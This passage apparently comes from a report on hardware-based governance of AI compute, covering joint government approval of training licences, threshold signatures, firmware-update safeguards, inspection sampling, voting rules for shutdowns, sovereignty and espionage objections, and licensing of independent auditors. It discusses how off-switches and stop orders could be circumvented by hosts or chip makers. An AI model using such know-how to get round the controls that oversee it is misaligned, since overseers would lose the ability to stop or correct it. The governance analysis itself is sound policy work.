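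These ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in private. At least one rating is out of date, since protected environments can now cover more than one GPU. The general pattern is still convincing, because nobody has built an off-switch or a guarantee processor that has survived a serious physical attack. Ansari advises governments to fund the research rather than pass laws that assume the devices exist.

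### Joint approval

Governments that do not trust one another could share control of the hardware. A large training run would start, or continue, only if enough of them had signed a licence. The idea resembles the two-person rule for launching nuclear weapons, in which neither officer can act alone. Ansari found no prototype of this scheme and rates it the most speculative of the 20 mechanisms.

The cryptography is fairly simple. A device can store one public key for each government and count the valid signatures, or the governments can each hold a share of one private key and combine their shares to produce a single signature. Counting signatures leaves a record of who approved what. Sharing a key suits Petrie's off-switch circuits better, because each circuit has room to check only one signature. Every government would then have to contribute to almost 17,000 signatures a second for the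 reference cluster, so computers would do the signing and officials would set the policy.

Firmware updates need at least as much protection as licences. Suppose three governments must approve each licence but the chip maker alone can sign firmware. The chip maker, or a government that puts pressure on it, could send an update that removes the need for all three approvals. To prevent this, each government could build the firmware from published source code and sign the proposed update only if it matches.

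If every signatory must approve firmware updates, each has a second way to cause a shutdown. When the hardware blocks accelerators that miss a required update, a government could stop the cluster at the next deadline by refusing to approve the update, without voting for a shutdown. Designers could avoid this by letting the old firmware stay valid until the governments have approved a new version, but a government could then delay the repair of a flaw it was exploiting.

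Shared inspection works better if each party chooses for itself which machines to examine. If the owner has altered 1% of the trays, a team that opens 100 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one altered tray. Two such teams choosing independently have a combined chance of 87%, and neither has to trust the other's choice. The parties can also share devices without agreeing on a trusted manufacturer if each can check the other's equipment, as in the Secure Gateway Device.

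### When one party refuses to sign

The effect of a refusal depends on whether the hardware needs permission to run or an order to stop.

| Approval rule | If the hardware needs a licence | If the hardware waits for a stop order |
|---|---|---|
| All parties must sign | Any one party can stop the cluster | Any one party can keep it running |
| A majority must sign | It runs while a majority agrees | It stops when a majority agrees |
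| One signature is enough | Any one party can keep it running | Any one party can stop it |

Giving every party a veto over licences is the most cautious rule, and it would cause frequent shutdowns. Suppose that five governments renew a licence every month, and each refuses 2% of the time for reasons that have nothing to do with safety, such as a trade dispute. The chance of at least one refusal in a year is

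1 − 0.98⁶⁰ = 70%.

If three of five signatures are enough, at least three governments would have to refuse in the same month, and the chance of that happening in a year is about 0.1%.

As with Guillotine's administrators, this assumes that the votes are independent. If three of the five governments are allies that always vote together, they can stop the cluster whenever they like, and the chance of a political shutdown rises to about 22% a year. They can also license a dangerous run over the objections of the other two. The choice of members therefore matters more than the exact number of votes, and governments would probably spend longer negotiating it than the engineering. Two states can't form a majority without agreeing, so they have to accept either mutual vetoes or a third party with the deciding vote.

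If the parties can't agree to renew a licence, it expires and the hardware stops, which favours whoever wants it stopped. Stop orders can also expire. For example, any one government could halt a cluster for 72 hours, after which the order would lapse unless a majority extended it. This allows a fast response without giving anyone a permanent veto. A three-day halt of the reference cluster would still cost about $84 million in lost revenue, so the agreement would have to limit how often each government could use this power. A hazardous model could also restart if the other governments needed more than three days to understand the evidence.

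Ansari lists an unresponsive signatory as an open problem. Counting silence as a refusal would let a broken connection act as a veto, but counting it as approval would give an adversary a reason to cut the connection. A device could instead keep running at reduced speed until the signatory replied or a deadline passed.

Under any voting rule, the machines would still be on one government's territory. If that government loses a vote, it can expel the inspectors and start disabling the devices, but disabling them on thousands of chips would be slow. Joint control would therefore give the other parties a warning and some time to respond, but it would not guarantee that the host complies.

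### Sovereignty, espionage and coercion

Many governments would object to foreigners having any power over computers on their soil. A few states produce advanced chips, with the United States dominant, and the ability to disable those chips remotely would give them leverage over all other countries. Ansari writes that Petrie and colleagues themselves doubt that fully automatic checks on the device are feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty.

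The usual remedy is to require approval from a majority of governments. This does little for countries that have no chip industry and no large data centres, since they would probably not be among the signatories. A more modest remedy would leave the switch with the host country, whose own staff would carry out a stop while foreign inspectors confirmed it with their own meters. This resembles the IAEA's role and would be easier to accept. It would not compel an unwilling host to act, but the other governments would know it had refused.

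Espionage is a more technical objection, since equipment that records what a cluster computes could expose trade secrets or military work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even compulsory location checks would open new ways to attack chips, including those of American allies. A chip maker's government could also plant a weakness during design or manufacturing that would affect every chip in the production run.

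The proposed remedies are open designs, devices that report only whether the work complied, and checks in a facility both parties trust. Purely mathematical proofs would reveal even less, but Ansari reports that they take too much computing for large training runs. The paper also concludes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. The parties would have to decide how much to reveal, and would probably reveal less about military clusters, where a rival most wants assurance.

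The risk of coercive shutdown is the hardest objection to answer. A state that controls licences could withhold them, or threaten to, during a dispute over trade or territory. Requiring majority approval would make this harder, and longer licences would give the victim time to negotiate. Hardware that slows chips instead of stopping them would also reduce the damage. But each remedy makes the supervisory layer slower or weaker in a real emergency. Repeated threats would eventually stop working, because customers would turn to other suppliers. In one economic model that Ansari cites, very strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development.

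Governments could misuse the same power at home, for example to protect established AI companies from competitors or to punish critics. Court review is the main safeguard in the American proposals. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also have required that Congress receive every emergency order and a twice-yearly report on how officials had used the authority.

### Independent auditors and who would license them

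Private auditors who belong to neither a government nor an AI company could do some of this work. Schiff has supported the idea since before the MONITOR Act, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

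Under a House draft from June 2026, CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit whether developers met transparency rules. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the draft would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for all its work. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts also rely on such organisations, while the SAFE AI Act has the government do the testing.

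ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a market of independent auditors does not yet exist. It proposes that the government do the first audits and gradually hand the work over to government-approved private firms. This seems sensible for supervisory hardware in particular, because finding an altered network card is very different from reading a company's safety policy. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits, whose highest level includes visits at short notice, destructive tests on sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The scale's developers consider that level not yet feasible.

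Money is less of a problem than skill. The reference cluster would need about 17 inspectors a day to supervise repairs, or about 24 employees if each works five days a week. At an assumed $250,000 a year each, they would cost

24 × $250,000 = $6 million a year,

or 0.06% of the cluster's potential revenue of about $10 billion. CAISI's whole proposed budget would cover only about 17 such clusters, so a fee on the companies would be a better source of funds. The fee should go to the regulator, which would then assign the auditors. An auditor that a company chooses and pays directly has a reason to overlook problems. A letter to Senate leaders that ARI (2026) published in September, with more than a dozen other groups, makes a related point about voluntary audits, which reach only as far as the companies allow.

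Auditors are better suited to inspecting than to operating the switch. A private audit firm that stopped the reference cluster by mistake could face a claim for $28 million a day, so it would hesitate even when it had good evidence. It could hold one of several keys if the law protected it from such claims. Otherwise it should report to a public body that can order the stop.

Licensing auditors is harder across borders. The Chinese government is unlikely to trust an auditor licensed by CAISI, and the US government would not trust one that answers to a Chinese ministry. Each government could send its own auditors to the other's sites, or a treaty body could license firms that both accept. A cheaper option is to follow the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's enforcement. That could work for customer identity checks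 and cloud records, where mistakes are easy to correct. But a government would probably insist on having its own inspectors in a rival's data centres before giving up a training run that the rival might secretly continue.
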